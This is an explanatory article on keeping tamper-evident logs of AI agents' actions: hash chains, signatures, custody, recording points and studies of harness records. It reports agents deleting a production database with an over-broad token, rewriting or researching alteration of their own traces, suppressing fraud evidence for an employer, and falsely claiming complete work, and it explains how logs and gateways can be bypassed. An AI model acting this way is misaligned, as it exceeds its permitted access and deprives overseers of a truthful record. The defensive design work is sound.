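# Tamper-evident logs of AI agents' actions: how to keep them and who should hold them

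## What a log can prove, and what changes when AI agents run the systems that hold it

A log is a computer system's record of events, written as they happen, usually with one entry per event in time order. A typical entry gives the time, the account or program that acted, the action and its result. Engineers use logs to find faults, security staff to trace intrusions, and auditors, regulators and courts to determine who did what.

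An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It can read files, run commands, send messages and use the passwords and keys of the organisation that deployed it. The harness, which is the software that drives the model and passes on its requests, usually writes the log of the agent's actions.

A log of an agent's actions matters most when somebody disputes what the agent did. A customer may want to know whether an agent opened their file, or an insurer may want to know whether anyone approved a payment. The deploying organisation, meaning the firm or public body that uses the agent and is responsible for it, is often a party to the dispute and often holds the only log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging package for agents, as saying that a vendor who hands over its own logs and asks for trust "breaks the oldest rule in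 assurance". The problem is worse when the agents also run the servers, storage, keys and backups that the log depends on.

### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if it has an entry for every event it should cover. A reader may want both, and will usually want each entry to be true as well. A log can have one of these properties without the others, though people tend to use the word "reliable" for all three.

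Suppose an agent opens a supplier's invoice for £8,200, replaces the supplier's bank account number on file, and pays the £8,200 to the new account without a manager's approval. An accurate log has an entry for each of these steps and none for an approval. The actual log could differ from this in several ways.

| What goes wrong | Entries unchanged? | Log complete? | Entries true? |
|---|---|---|---|
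| A month later, someone with access changes £8,200 to £820 | No | Yes | No |
| A setting in the harness skips changes to supplier records, so the log has no entry for the new bank account | Yes | No | Yes |
| The harness writes "approved by finance manager" beside the payment | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone who tests only for changed entries will catch the altered amount but accept the other two logs. The log with the missing entry is perhaps the most troublesome, because every entry in it is accurate, yet a reader would wrongly conclude that an agent only opened an invoice and paid it.

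Deletion affects both integrity and completeness. If somebody removes an entry after the harness wrote it, the record has changed, but a reader who has only the surviving file cannot tell a deleted entry from one that was never written. To tell them apart, the reader needs something from outside the file, such as an earlier count of its entries. To check whether an entry is true, the reader needs other evidence about the event itself, such as the bank's own record of the payment or a log of the same actions kept by a separate party outside the agent's control.

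### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns an input of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash. If someone changes £8,200 to £820 in a file of a million entries, the new hash bears no visible relation to the old one. Two different files could share a hash, since there are more possible files than hashes, but finding such a pair by brute force would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume, as is usual in the field, that an attacker can neither find two inputs with the same hash nor forge a digital signature. If either assumption failed for the functions in use, the guarantees that depend on it would fail too.

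The keeper of a log computes a hash of the day's file and gives those 32 bytes to somebody else. A year later, a reader hashes the file again and compares the two results. If they match, the file is the same to the last bit. If they differ, something has changed, though the comparison alone does not show which entry changed or who changed it. Anyone who can edit the file can also compute a new hash for the edited version, so a hash stored with the log protects against disk errors but very little against deliberate tampering.

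A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer's software combines a secret private key with the file's hash to produce a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits that file. The US standards agency NIST lists signed hashes among the ways to protect audit records in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, because an organisation can share the public key freely while keeping the private key secret.

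A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes, but not when they did so. Whoever controls the key can alter last month's log and sign the new version with last month's date. They can also sign two versions of the same day's log and show them to different readers, and both signatures will be valid.

Hashes and signatures make a log tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect later changes, but they don't make it tamper-proof, because they can't prevent those changes. Crosby and Wallach regard prevention as impractical once a dishonest keeper holds the records, since the keeper can always destroy them. Some physical media come closer to being tamper-proof. NIST's catalogue includes write-once discs but excludes tapes and USB drives with a write-protect switch, because whoever sets the switch can set it back. Tamper-evidence is still useful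 alongside a write-once disc, because the disc can be shredded.

Detecting tampering does not restore the original text, so an investigator who finds a mismatch learns that the record is damaged but may never learn what it contained. Detection also requires someone to check the log, and Crosby and Wallach make this part of their definition of tamper-evident. If the keeper of a log knows that nobody will check a new entry, the keeper can alter it undiscovered, and the log is not tamper-evident, whatever mathematics it uses.

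### Writer, custodian and reader

Every log has a writer, who creates the entries, a custodian, who stores them and decides who may read, change or delete them, and a reader, who relies on them. On a home computer, one person may fill all three roles. In a dispute, it matters who fills which role, because each party has different opportunities to mislead the others.

Crosby and Wallach build their system around this division, under other names. Their "clients" produce events, a "logger" stores them, and "auditors" check the logger's work. They never trust the logger. They trust a client only while it is inserting an event, and they accept that a malicious client could insert garbage. They promise only that once a client has correctly inserted an event, nobody can hide or alter it without detection, even if that client later conspires with the logger. This holds only if clients pass the logger's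 signed statements to auditors immediately and at least one auditor is incorruptible.

Ordinary audit logging in companies is less suspicious. It relies on an arrangement of staff, in which the person under scrutiny does not run the log server. An accounts clerk who makes a fraudulent payment leaves a trace in a system that the clerk cannot edit, and the system administrator who could edit it has no part in the fraud. NIST's catalogue addresses the case where this breaks down. It warns that people with privileged access to a system, when that same system audits them, may inhibit the auditing or modify the records. Its remedies all put some distance between the administrator and the record:

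- The organisation stores audit records on a physically different system from the one under audit.
- Only a subset of the privileged users may manage the logging, and others may have read-only access.
- Moving or deleting audit records takes the approval of two authorised people, and the organisation considers rotating that duty so that the same pair do not come to an understanding.
- Analysis of the commands that privileged users run takes place on a separate system, where those users have no special rights.

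Each of these rules assumes that the organisation has another person to give the job to. An organisation could try to meet the same rules with agents, putting one in charge of the servers and another in charge of the log. Whether that counts as separation depends on details that are not on the organisation chart. If both agents use the same credentials, there is no separation. If they run on the same model, an instruction that misleads one may well mislead the other, so approval by two such agents is much weaker than approval by two people. NIST has proposed versions of its catalogue adapted to AI, which it calls "overlays", and the planned series covers both single agents and systems of several.

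Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, also assumed that the logging machine is trustworthy at first, until an attacker captures it. Their method prevents the attacker from reading the entries written before the capture, or from modifying or destroying them without detection. Entries written after the capture get no such protection. The method suits a break-in, and it can also suit an agent that works properly for months and then follows a malicious instruction it found in an email, provided that somebody can establish when the change occurred. But if an agent has administered the logging machine from the beginning, a reader who doubts the agent has no earlier, trustworthy stretch of log to rely on. It is therefore safer to design for Crosby and Wallach's assumption that the custodian may be dishonest from the first entry.

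### The powers that come with administration

Agents that run infrastructure need broad access to create and delete storage, renew keys, restore backups and install software. Most of these powers could also be used to tamper with a log. NIST's catalogue reflects this by extending protection beyond the records to the log settings, audit reports and logging tools.

A hypothetical firm shows how the powers over a log tend to become concentrated. The firm has 5,000 agents, and each performs 2,000 recorded actions a day. Its log grows by 10 million entries a day, or about 116 a second on average. At about 1 kilobyte an entry, that is 10 gigabytes a day and 3.65 terabytes a year. Computers can handle this volume. Crosby and Wallach's prototype processed 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009, about fifteen times the firm's average rate. But a person reading one entry a minute,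 without sleep, would need 19 years to read one day's entries, so in practice people rely on reports from software that reads the log.

Most of the firm's agents deal with orders, invoices and customers, and some write code. A smaller group, the infrastructure agents, runs the firm's cloud account. The firm's two human engineers hold the master login for that account. The firm also has a compliance officer and a small internal audit team.

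| Power over | What the holder could do to the record | Who holds it in the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Logging configuration | Keep certain kinds of event out of the log | Infrastructure agents |
| Storage | Alter or delete entries | Infrastructure agents |
| Retention settings | Let entries expire before anyone asks for them | The compliance officer chooses the period; infrastructure agents apply it |
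| Signing keys | Sign an altered log so that it passes the signature check | Infrastructure agents, which administer the key store |
| Clocks | Give entries false times or a false order | Infrastructure agents |
| Backups | Remove or replace the copies that would expose a change | Infrastructure agents |
| Access rights | Take any of the other powers, or shut a reader out | The two engineers and the infrastructure agents |
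| Checking software | Report a failed check as a pass | Coding agents write it; infrastructure agents install it; internal audit reads the results |

Nobody at the firm decided to give the infrastructure agents control over the evidence. Each row is sensible to delegate, and a lone system administrator in a small company has always had much the same responsibilities. Maintaining clocks, for example, looks routine. NIST's control has organisations take the time stamps for audit records from internal system clocks, which somebody has to maintain.

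The rows matter in combination. An agent that controlled storage without the signing key could change an entry, but the signature would no longer match. With the key as well, it could produce a log that passed the signature check but still differed from last week's backup. At this firm the same agents also hold the backups and install the program that would compare the two, so internal audit could follow all its procedures and see nothing wrong.

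A human administrator in that position could lose their reputation and career, and an investigator can question them under oath. Organisations have relied on these deterrents more than they acknowledge in their security policies, and none of them applies to an agent. The early evidence on whether agents would use such powers against a log is not reassuring. *The Perfect Crime* (Qin, Schmotz and colleagues, September 2026) reported that nine of the ten locally run agents tested could delete or rewrite the traces of their own sessions when they had full access to the machine. The evaluation group METR (2026) reported that agents involved in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face had researched how to alter their own transcripts.

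An agent may also tamper for its employer's benefit. Rivasseau and Fung (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 recent models into an invented scenario in which evidence of fraud and harm threatened a company's profits. Most chose to suppress the evidence, though some resisted firmly. Because the scenario was invented, the result cannot show how often this would happen in a real business. Still, an outside reader of a log has to allow for an agent that hides evidence to protect the firm, as well as one that deceives the firm.

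None of the eight powers in the table lets the firm's agents alter a 32-byte hash that an outsider received yesterday. If the agents rewrite yesterday's log today, the outsider can use the hash to show that the file has changed. But the hash doesn't help the outsider detect events that the logging configuration left out, or entries that were false when the harness wrote them.

### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

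One incident shows how much damage an AI agent can do with a single credential. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was in a staging environment, a test version of the software that customers do not use, when it ran into a problem with a credential. In an unrelated file, it found an API token, a string of characters that lets one program give orders to another service. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, that held the live customer database. The incident involved business data, not a log, and nobody has suggested that the agent was trying to conceal anything.

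PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that Crane first said three months of reservations were gone, along with new customer sign-ups. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete.

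The backups were no help to PocketOS during those three days. Crane said that the same call had erased them, and Railway's documentation had listed as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In Railway's later, slightly different account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the customer's control panel. In either version, one token gave control over both the data and the backups PocketOS was relying on, but not over the separate "disaster backups" that Railway keeps off site for its own purposes.

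If PocketOS had stored its agents' logs on that volume, they would have been lost with everything else, and recovering them would have depended on a copy that PocketOS did not control. In the meantime, Crane had the agent's own explanation. When asked what had happened, the agent apologetically listed the rules it had broken. Live Science points out that such text comes from patterns in training data and in the conversation so far. The list may have been accurate, but the agent under investigation wrote it after the event, and an investigator would much rather have Railway's record of incoming calls.

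Railway has since delayed deletions through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions in its dashboard. Abdelwahab also explains that the token had account-wide scope, the broadest Railway offers, although the work required less. A narrower token would probably have prevented the deletion. Narrower tokens suit a coding agent, which should not be deleting production storage, but they help less with the made-up firm's infrastructure agents, whose work includes deleting it.

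A provider's emergency copy also doesn't cover every kind of loss. Another Railway customer, who had destroyed data with a command inside the database, later asked for the same rescue in a support thread (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*) and was told that the two cases were very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, which is an infrastructure-level event, and Railway keeps safeguards for those. A provider can't easily tell a destructive command inside a database from ordinary use, and the same is true when an agent changes one line of a log.

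## Recording actions at a point the agent does not control

Hashes, signatures and backups protect only the entries that were written, so the first decision in designing a log is where to record the agent's actions.

An action passes through several places before it takes effect. When one of the invented firm's agents pays an invoice, the model replies with a request for a payment tool. The harness reads the request and calls the tool, perhaps through a gateway, a program that passes messages between two others. A program starts on one of the firm's machines, an encrypted message crosses the network, and the bank receives an instruction to pay £8,200. Software could record the payment at any of these places, and the agent could also describe it afterwards.

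| Recording point | What it captures | What it misses | Who can switch it off at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Whatever the agent writes about its work | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong | The agent |
| The harness | Prompts, replies, tool calls and their results | Anything the harness drops, and what a command does once it is running | Coding agents that maintain the harness, and often the agent itself |
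| A gateway in front of the model | Every request to the model and every reply | Effects on the machine, and the last tool result of a run | Infrastructure agents |
| A gateway in front of tools | Each call that passes through it, with its arguments | Actions through the harness's built-in tools | Infrastructure agents, and anyone who can turn the built-in tools on |
| The operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The reason for an action, and work on other machines | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
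| The network | Addresses, times and amounts of data | The content of encrypted traffic, and anything that stays on one machine | Infrastructure agents |
| The party acted upon | The request as it arrived, and its effect there | Everything that never reached that party | Only that party |

### How good each point is

The agent's own report is the easiest record to get and the least reliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used the tool calls to work out which files each agent had opened. It counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Even by that standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a complete review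 or did not mention the gap. The jobs were designed to test thoroughness, so simpler work would probably produce lower rates. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation by Tang and colleagues to tie agents' reports of their work to command traces, file differences and checks of the system's actual state. The evaluation in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) already relies only on evidence from channels that the agents cannot manipulate.

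The harness's transcript is much better evidence than the agent's report, and Smyth and colleagues used transcripts to catch the false claims. However, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite. In an ordinary operating system, the audit trail is written by the kernel, the core program that controls access to the hardware. By contrast, *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, an agent's transcript comes from the process being audited and goes into files that the agent's own tools can modify. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the harness sign a receipt for every tool call with a key that the model does not have. The model then can't pass off an invented call as a real one, but whoever controls the harness still controls the key.

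Moving the recorder to a separate machine helps only if the agent's actions pass through it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks who is requesting a tool call, and whether they are allowed to make it, before the tool runs. The gateway keeps its rules and log on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. When Kodathala tested it with two harnesses whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still on, the model carried out the sensitive action through those tools and never called the gateway, so the gateway's log would have shown nothing wrong. An organisation using a gateway therefore has to turn off the overlapping tools or give the gateway the only copy of the passwords that the action needs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also describes recording tool calls as they pass, and states that this does not guarantee a complete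 record.

Recording at the operating system also covers the built-in tools, because any program that opens a file or a network connection must go through the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. A kernel record alone is hard to interpret because it may show a command shell writing to a file without the instruction that explains why. AgentSight therefore also captures the agent's conversation with the model, just before encryption and after decryption, and links it to the kernel record by process ancestry, timing and matching text. It slowed three coding jobs by an average of 2.9%.

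Those links break when an agent arranges for something to happen later. If it schedules a job, the system's scheduler may run that job long after the agent's own process has ended. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a label to each file the agent writes and passes the label on to any program that later opens the file, so an investigator can trace the job back to the conversation that led to it. This worked in both of the paper's case studies and slowed the work by at most 8%, but Bao, Liu and colleagues have not yet measured how often the labels miss a link or create a false one. Both tools run on the machine they observe, so an agent with administrator rights there could remove them, and the firm's infrastructure agents have those rights on every machine.

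Network equipment records less because encryption hides the content of most traffic, but it can block routes that bypass a recorder. The log from a gateway in front of the model is much stronger evidence if the network blocks every other route from the harness to the model.

The deploying organisation has the least influence over records kept by the party that received the action. For the payment, that party is the bank, and for PocketOS it was Railway. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt for each action, and contrasts this with several existing schemes in which the agent's operator holds the signing key. However, a bank can confirm a payment of £8,200 without knowing which agent made it or what that agent had read. A change to the firm's own supplier file may not reach any outside party.

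### What an outsider can check in a harness's record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited 16 open-source agent frameworks and found that only the harness wrote the record in every one. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log to which the harness only added entries, in one case with a checksum that the harness computed itself. The other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these classifications and had to quote a file and line for each, and a model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16. Human annotators re-checked other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit left out harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code.

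The researchers ran five of these harnesses on 14 coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated failures from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs.

One experiment tested whether a harness's record of its own run could be trusted. The researchers gave the harness aider a hash chain, which links each entry to the one before so that later changes can be detected, and then made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never made. The hash chain verified on all 28 records because aider had computed it over the false versions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a paper from October 2026, proves formally that sealing the submitted entries cannot show that none are missing.

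SWE-agent, another widely used harness, lost information without any interference. It accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, or used an argument that SWE-agent did not allow, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a new one, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing, and 19 of the 28 records were incomplete as a result. Nearly all the missing calls had been rejected and never ran, so their absence did not conceal changes to the system, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the agent had tried to do. Across all the harnesses tested, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

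Three AI models and a panel of people then read the harnesses' records. With the records, the models identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. To test whether readers would notice a false record, the researchers removed, changed or invented one item in copies of 115 records. They refined the alterations until a model that saw both versions side by side could not pick out the altered one significantly more often than chance.

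| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected most of the alterations but wrongly flagged two in five clean records. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most useful of the three models, but it still missed half of the alterations. All three also overrated their evidence. They classed 18 to 55 percentage points more of their citations as corroborated than were supported by anything beyond the agent's own words.

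Missing entries were especially hard to spot. When the researchers asked outright whether aider's records were faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 records with an invented statement. It flagged 7 of the 14 with a missing reply, but it also flagged 5 of 13 honest records, so it detected missing replies little better than by guessing. A stronger model might catch more invented text, but a clean omission may leave no sign in the record for it to detect.

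### Comparing two accounts

Dai and colleagues' solution is a second writer, a program outside the harness's control that separately records the same actions. In their system, a proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. A monitor on the machine logged every program that started, every file that changed and, in later experiments, whether each program reported success or failure. Both wrote to a ledger, a separate log that the harness could not edit.

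To compare the ledger with the harness's record, software splits both into small units, such as one message, one tool call's arguments or one tool result, and checks whether each unit has a match in the other. Units found only in the ledger are omissions from the record, and units found only in the record are ones the harness invented or changed.

The invoice example shows why both directions matter. If the harness leaves the change of bank account out of the record, the first comparison finds the omission because the ledger still has the tool call. If the harness writes "approved by finance manager", the second comparison finds no source for those words in the ledger. If somebody changes £8,200 to £820 in the record, the first comparison finds the true amount missing from the record, and the second finds the false amount missing from the ledger. But a ledger of model traffic would also lack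 a real approval that a manager gave on screen, so the firm would need a separate record from its approval system.

In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all their matching rules before producing any records. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations in runs with GPT-5.5. The check for invented or changed units flagged none of the 84 clean records, and the check for omissions flagged 15, all because of SWE-agent's missing calls. As a control, the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different task, and the software flagged every one.

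In an earlier test on held-back records from DeepSeek runs, the software caught 109 of 115 alterations. Its false-alarm rate is less certain, because the rules have to exempt text that harnesses legitimately write without passing it through the model. The software flagged 37 of 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions chosen in advance, and one after the researchers read some of the records and added more exemptions.

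The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would pass. None of its 65 attempts with new text succeeded. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence did, because the software checked only whether the sentence had occurred, not how many times. A revised rule caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it raised a few false alarms on one harness.

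A harness could also falsify both what the model sees and what the record contains. In another experiment, the researchers made a harness report failed tests as passed before the model saw the results, so the ledger of model traffic contained the same false results. The monitor on the machine exposed this in all 11 runs where the harness had a failed test to misreport, because the test program itself had reported failure. The firm should likewise record at two points at least, one near the model and one near where actions take effect.

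The researchers built and ran these tests themselves, using short coding tasks in a sandbox (an isolated test environment). Long-running work with payments, emails and customers could produce records that are harder to match. The machine monitor logged whether a program succeeded but not what it printed, so a change to the final result, which never goes back to the model, can go unnoticed.

The method assumes that the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model except through the proxy. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers enforced this with network restrictions, and no connection bypassed the proxy. They also assume that the second writer's operator is honest, because an operator could rewrite the ledger and only a copy held by someone else would reveal the change. The researchers retrieved such a copy from the model provider for all 708 model calls in those runs, and it matched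 the ledger byte for byte. At the invented firm, the infrastructure agents would normally operate the proxy, the monitor and the ledger, so the firm could not assume an honest operator unless it gave that job to someone else.

### Before or after the action

A recorder can write an entry before an action, after it, or both. If it writes only afterwards, it may never record an action that crashes the machine or deletes the log. An entry written beforehand shows what the agent was about to do, but not whether it happened.

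*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which each entry states whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. It is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and may change. Under the draft, the recorder must log a decision to block an action before the action would have run, because a refusal logged later does not show that the check stopped anything. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires an entry before any action that moves money, changes an outside system or delegates work to another agent. A second entry should then record the outcome.

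For the £8,200 payment, the first entry would record the amount, the account and the decision to allow it. The second would record the bank's answer and the first entry's identifier. If the second is missing, an investigator knows to ask the bank what happened. Doing this for all its agents' actions would increase the firm's log from 10 million to 20 million entries a day.

The recorder itself writes the word "before" in an entry, so the word alone doesn't prove the order of events. The evidence is stronger if the gateway must store the first entry on a separate system before it releases the payment, and must refuse the payment if it can't store the entry. A fault in the logging system would then stop the firm's payments, so the firm may want to apply this rule only to actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

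### What to put in each entry

A log entry is of little use if it records that an action happened but not enough detail to reconstruct it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but leaves out the query and the data that came back.

Bindschaedler and colleagues and *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) set out overlapping lists of fields to record. Applied to the payment, they come to roughly this:

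| Field | In the entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | The agent, its session and task, the time and a sequence number |
| Versions | The model, the harness, the tools and the payment rules in force |
| Request | The amount, account and invoice number exactly as the model gave them |
| Decision | Which rule allowed the payment |
| Approval | The approver's identity and what they saw, or "none" |
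| Execution | The exact instruction that went to the bank |
| Result | The bank's response and its reference number |
| Sources | Hashes of the invoice and supplier record that the agent read |

The request and the execution need separate fields because software between the model and the bank may change an instruction. Writing "none" under approval lets a reader distinguish a payment without approval from an incomplete entry. If a manager approved the payment, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a digital signature that ties the manager to that payment, since a harness can easily write a name. The bank's reference number lets an investigator find the same payment in the bank's records.

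There is less agreement about whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for developers to record it, including plans that the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and model providers' contracts may forbid logging it. Reasoning may help an investigator understand why an agent acted, but it is poor evidence of what the agent did, for the same reason that the agent's final report is.

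### The cost in volume and privacy

The ledger takes a modest amount of storage. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but in practice it took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. At those ratios, the firm, which already stores 10 gigabytes a day, would add between 11 and 28 more. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

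Operating-system records are bulkier. In Bao and colleagues' two case studies, each with five exchanges with a model, the system produced 165 raw entries in one and 126 in the other. If each of the firm's 10 million daily actions produced as many entries as one of these exchanges, the total would be 250 to 330 million a day. The firm would have to filter them, and any filter can leave out something important.

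Privacy is the harder problem, because a full record of model traffic contains whatever the agents have read, including customers' files, private emails and sometimes passwords. A second writer creates another copy that an intruder could steal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* therefore recommends selective logging and controls on who may read the logs. But the firm has to choose carefully what to leave out. A rule that skips supplier records because they contain bank details would also skip the change of account that made the payment suspicious.

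Sharif's draft goes further and bans raw inputs and outputs from the log. The recorder stores hashes instead, and any raw copy goes into a separate system with its own access controls. Without a raw copy, an investigator can use a hash to confirm suspected payment details but cannot read the details from it. But a hash of an eight-digit account number alone hides very little, because a computer can try all 100 million possible numbers in under a minute.

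Bindschaedler and colleagues instead encrypt the content of each event with its own key and put only a hash and basic details in the log. An organisation can then give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But each key derives from a master key for its batch, so anyone who obtains the master key can read the whole batch. Encryption also makes it possible to destroy evidence by deleting keys. If the firm's infrastructure agents did this, the log would still pass every integrity check, but nobody could read what the agents had done.

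## Linking entries so that later changes show

A single hash of a day's log shows that something has changed, but not where. A hash chain narrows down the location by giving each entry its own hash, which depends on that entry and every entry before it.

### Building a hash chain

The program that writes the log starts from a fixed value, h(0), such as a row of zeros. For each new entry it computes

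h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The comma means that the program joins the previous hash and the new entry end to end, then hashes the result. Four actions from the invoice example would give this log:

| i | entry(i) | Hash stored beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened invoice for £8,200 | h(1) = H(h(0), entry(1)) |
| 2 | Changed the supplier's bank account number | h(2) = H(h(1), entry(2)) |
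| 3 | Paid £8,200 to the supplier | h(3) = H(h(2), entry(3)) |
| 4 | Marked the invoice as paid | h(4) = H(h(3), entry(4)) |

Although h(4) is only 32 bytes long, it depends on the text and order of all four entries. To check an entry, a reader hashes it together with the previous entry's stored hash and compares the result with the entry's own stored hash.

Suppose an intruder later rewrites entry 2 as "Viewed the supplier's bank account number", so that the payment looks routine. The check on entry 2 fails because h(2) was computed from the old text. The intruder can replace h(2) with a value that fits the new text, but then entry 3 fails, because h(3) was computed using the old h(2). Each repair moves the failure to the next entry, until the intruder reaches the end of the file.

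| Hashes the intruder replaces | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Stored h(4) against an outsider's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Same |
| h(2) | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Same |
| h(2) and h(3) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Same |
| h(2), h(3) and h(4) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Different |

A reader has to check every link in the file and compare the last hash with a copy kept outside the file, because either check alone would miss some of these changes.

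### Recomputing the chain or cutting off its end

The last row of the table shows the chain's main weakness. The hash function is public and the chain contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file, including the illustrative firm's infrastructure agents, can recompute every hash from the changed entry onward. For the firm's 10 gigabytes of daily entries, this would take one ordinary processor core less than a minute.

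Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If somebody deletes entries 3 and 4, the two that remain pass every check, and nothing in the file shows that the log was once longer. It looks as though the agent changed a bank account number and then stopped.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their own logging system by tampering with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two. On its own, the hash chain detected every reordering, but it missed an edit or deletion of the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash. The chain would have missed tampering at every position if the attacker had also recomputed the later hashes.

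The researchers also created ten forks, in which two versions of a log share a beginning and then diverge. Checking the chain revealed none of them, because each version was consistent with itself. The researchers detected all ten by comparing the forks with hashes of the original log that they had placed on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain.

### Publishing a hash outside

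A dishonest service that certifies when documents existed could backdate a certificate for a favoured customer. To prevent this, *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Stuart Haber and W. Scott Stornetta, 1991) proposed that the service link each certificate to the one before it, which usually belongs to another customer. A backdated certificate would then not fit between two that other customers already held. Customers send only a hash of the document, so the service never sees the document itself.

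This method, called linked timestamping, became commercially available in January 1995, when the company Surety launched a service. Such services also publish their latest hash from time to time where many people will see it, such as in a printed newspaper. Even the service itself then can't change earlier entries without contradicting published copies of the hash, which it can't recall.

The firm could do the same by sending its latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals. If the outsider has h(4), altering an earlier entry and recomputing the chain produces an h(4) that doesn't match the outsider's copy, and deleting entries 3 and 4 leaves a log without that hash. The method uses no secret key that an agent could steal.

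A published hash shows that an entry existed by the time of publication, but somebody could have prepared the entry weeks before. To set an earliest time as well, the firm can copy the last published hash into the log as an entry. Nobody could have known that value in advance, so everything after it in the chain must have been added later. Neither limit shows when the recorded event took place.

Entries that the firm has written since its last published hash have no such protection. At 116 entries a second, an hourly hash leaves up to about 417,000 entries exposed, and a hash every minute leaves about 7,000. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 100 test transactions and assumed fees to estimate the cost of publishing hashes. Their estimate was about $2.30 per 1,000 hashes on a cheap network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, so the firm could publish one every minute for a little over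 $3 a day. The same schedule would cost nearly $10,000 a day on Ethereum's main network. Emailing the hash to an auditor would cost almost nothing, but everyone who relied on it would have to trust the auditor.

### Changing the key after every entry

A secret key can also protect the newest entries, if the machine erases it before an intruder breaks in. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee described this idea in 1997, using a new key for each period of time. Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 system changes the key after every entry.

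The logging machine and a trusted computer elsewhere begin with the same secret key, K(1). For each entry, the logging machine goes through four steps:

1. It computes the chain hash h(i) as before.
2. It computes a tag from h(i) and the current key K(i). The tag is a keyed hash, or message authentication code, which nobody can produce without the key.
3. It computes the next key, K(i+1) = H(K(i)).
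4. It erases K(i).

An intruder who takes over after entry 3 will find K(4) on the machine. To rewrite entry 2, the intruder would need a tag made with K(2), but getting K(2) from K(4) would mean running the hash function backwards, which nobody knows how to do. This protection of earlier entries is called forward security. The trusted computer still has K(1), so it can work out every later key and check every tag.

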